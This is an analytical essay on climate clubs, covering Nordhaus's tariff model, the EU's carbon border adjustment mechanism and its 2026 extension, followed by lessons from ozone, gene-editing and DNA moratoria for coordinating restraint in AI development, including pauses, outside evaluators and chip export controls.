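A *climate club* would make countries pay for staying out. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) modelled one whose members charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices with tariffs from 0% to 10%.

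The table gives his example for the United States, with a carbon price of $25 a tonne and other rich countries already in the club. The figures are in billions of 2011 dollars a year.

| Tariff on outsiders | US payoff if it joins | US payoff if it stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff on nonmembers, the United States does better by free-riding than by joining the club. With one, joining saves it $15.6 billion in trade losses and gains it another $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on outsiders. Most of the reward comes from those tariffs, and that gain would shrink as more countries joined, although a country that left a larger club would also face tariffs from more members.

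No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of 2–3% were enough to bring in every region. At $50 a tonne, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100 a tonne, most regions stayed out under nearly every tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the trade penalty does not. Across all combinations of carbon price and tariff, excluding those with no tariff, the European Union joined in 83%, the United States in 70%, China in 63%, India in 53% and coal-dependent South Africa in 45%.

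Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that governments would change trade law to allow the tariffs. He also warned that a club could endanger the world trading system. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a treaty covering all greenhouse gases, and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries. Governments reached one such agreement in 2016, when they extended the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the planet. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American manufacturers that sold alternatives to hydrofluorocarbons.

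### The EU's border levy

The nearest thing to a climate club is the European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism. It began charging for imports on 1 January 2026 and covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Nordhaus's tariff would apply to all imports from non-members. The EU charges only for the emissions from making the goods it covers, and deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid.

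Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU's carbon price is €75 a tonne. Once the levy applies in full, the importer owes €150. If the exporting country charges €25 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, its government collects €50 and the EU collects €100. The exporting government therefore has a reason to set a carbon price and keep the money. But it has to charge its producers for steel they sell elsewhere too, so the incentive is weak if little of the country's steel goes to the EU.

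The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) reports that Serbia has introduced an import tax similar to the EU's carbon border levy, Norway has adopted the EU's system and Britain plans its own levy for January 2027. An analyst told AFP that China had expanded its carbon market and Türkiye had launched one after years of preparation (AFP, via Daily Sabah). Mehling, Dolphin and Ritz (2024) doubt that the EU levy will do much to stop production moving abroad, its official purpose, but conclude that it has accelerated carbon pricing among the EU's trading partners.

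The timing suggests that the EU's levy more likely accelerated carbon pricing elsewhere than caused it. China opened its national carbon market in 2021, two years before the EU adopted the levy. The countries that have responded are also mostly rich or middle-income.

In the trade model used in *The potential of Carbon Border Adjustments to foster climate cooperation* (Beaufils, Wanner and Wenz, 2026), the levy led four countries to adopt carbon pricing. Their response raised the annual cut in world emissions from 399 to 691 million tonnes, according to Down To Earth's *EU carbon tariff could influence climate policies beyond its borders*. Even the larger cut is less than 2% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. China would take part only if the carbon price were below $20 a tonne, according to Lutz Ziegler's summary for the University of Würzburg. In Nordhaus's model, countries also dropped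 out as the price rose.

Political pressure inside and outside the EU could also weaken the levy. India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed it unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2025). The European Commission made a concession on fertiliser after farmers complained about prices. In July 2026 it proposed giving European producers free emission permits until 2038 instead of 2034, which would delay the full charge on imports.

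On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) to 417 more products, mostly made of steel and aluminium, from 2028. SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension* reports that the value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The deal would also allow temporary exemptions if prices rise for a sustained period, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. Trading partners that expect the EU to use those exemptions have less reason to change their own policies.

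### Choosing successes after the fact

Anyone who studies only successes can mistake a shared feature for a cause. American officials pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol, but Vice President Al Gore also flew to Kyoto in 1997 to rescue the climate negotiations there. Leadership alone therefore can't explain why the Montreal Protocol did so much better than the Kyoto Protocol.

Scientists' record of restraint is less impressive when failures are included. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from genetically edited embryos before scientists had settled the safety questions. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies. He had worked largely in secret, and his defection alone was enough to break the restraint. The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments may have succeeded partly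 because so few laboratories could do them at the time.

Hindsight can also make a problem look easier than it was. In 1980 European governments expected CFC controls to be expensive, and DuPont considered the available substitutes too costly or too toxic. The threat of regulation encouraged companies to develop better ones. The favourable payoffs of the late 1980s therefore resulted partly from earlier political action. Someone who compared the costs in 1980 might have classed ozone depletion as a problem that governments could not solve.

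### How AI differs

DuPont could replace CFCs with something more profitable. AI developers have no obvious safer product that would earn more than increasingly capable models, so they have less reason to welcome a ban. A country that acts alone may also gain little, because its restraint might only postpone the harm if a rival can still build a dangerous system. American cuts alone would likewise only have postponed ozone loss.

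The evidence of danger is also less clear for AI. Scientists could measure the ozone hole every spring, but they have no comparable way to measure the risk that people will lose control of AI. Incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may alarm the public as the ozone hole did, without showing how much restraint would be enough.

The recombinant DNA moratorium has a fairly direct counterpart in AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory agreed to pause. In 1974 the people who asked for a pause included those doing the experiments. An AI company can also profit from a model without publishing how it works, or use one privately for research, so secretly violating a pause would be worth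 more to the company than it was to a biologist. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a short pause is still possible when a company's own leaders want one.

Ostrom's findings are more encouraging for AI than for the climate in one respect, because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models and they know one another well. Outside evaluators working within the companies could monitor them. But American antitrust law may prevent the companies from setting and enforcing their own limits, whereas the Swiss villagers were free to make their own rules.

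Exclusion may also be easier. Very few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a club of governments could deny them to countries that refused to join. As with Nordhaus's tariffs, the threat would work only if losing the chips were worse for a country than joining. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of military power might stay out and pay for its own chip industry instead.
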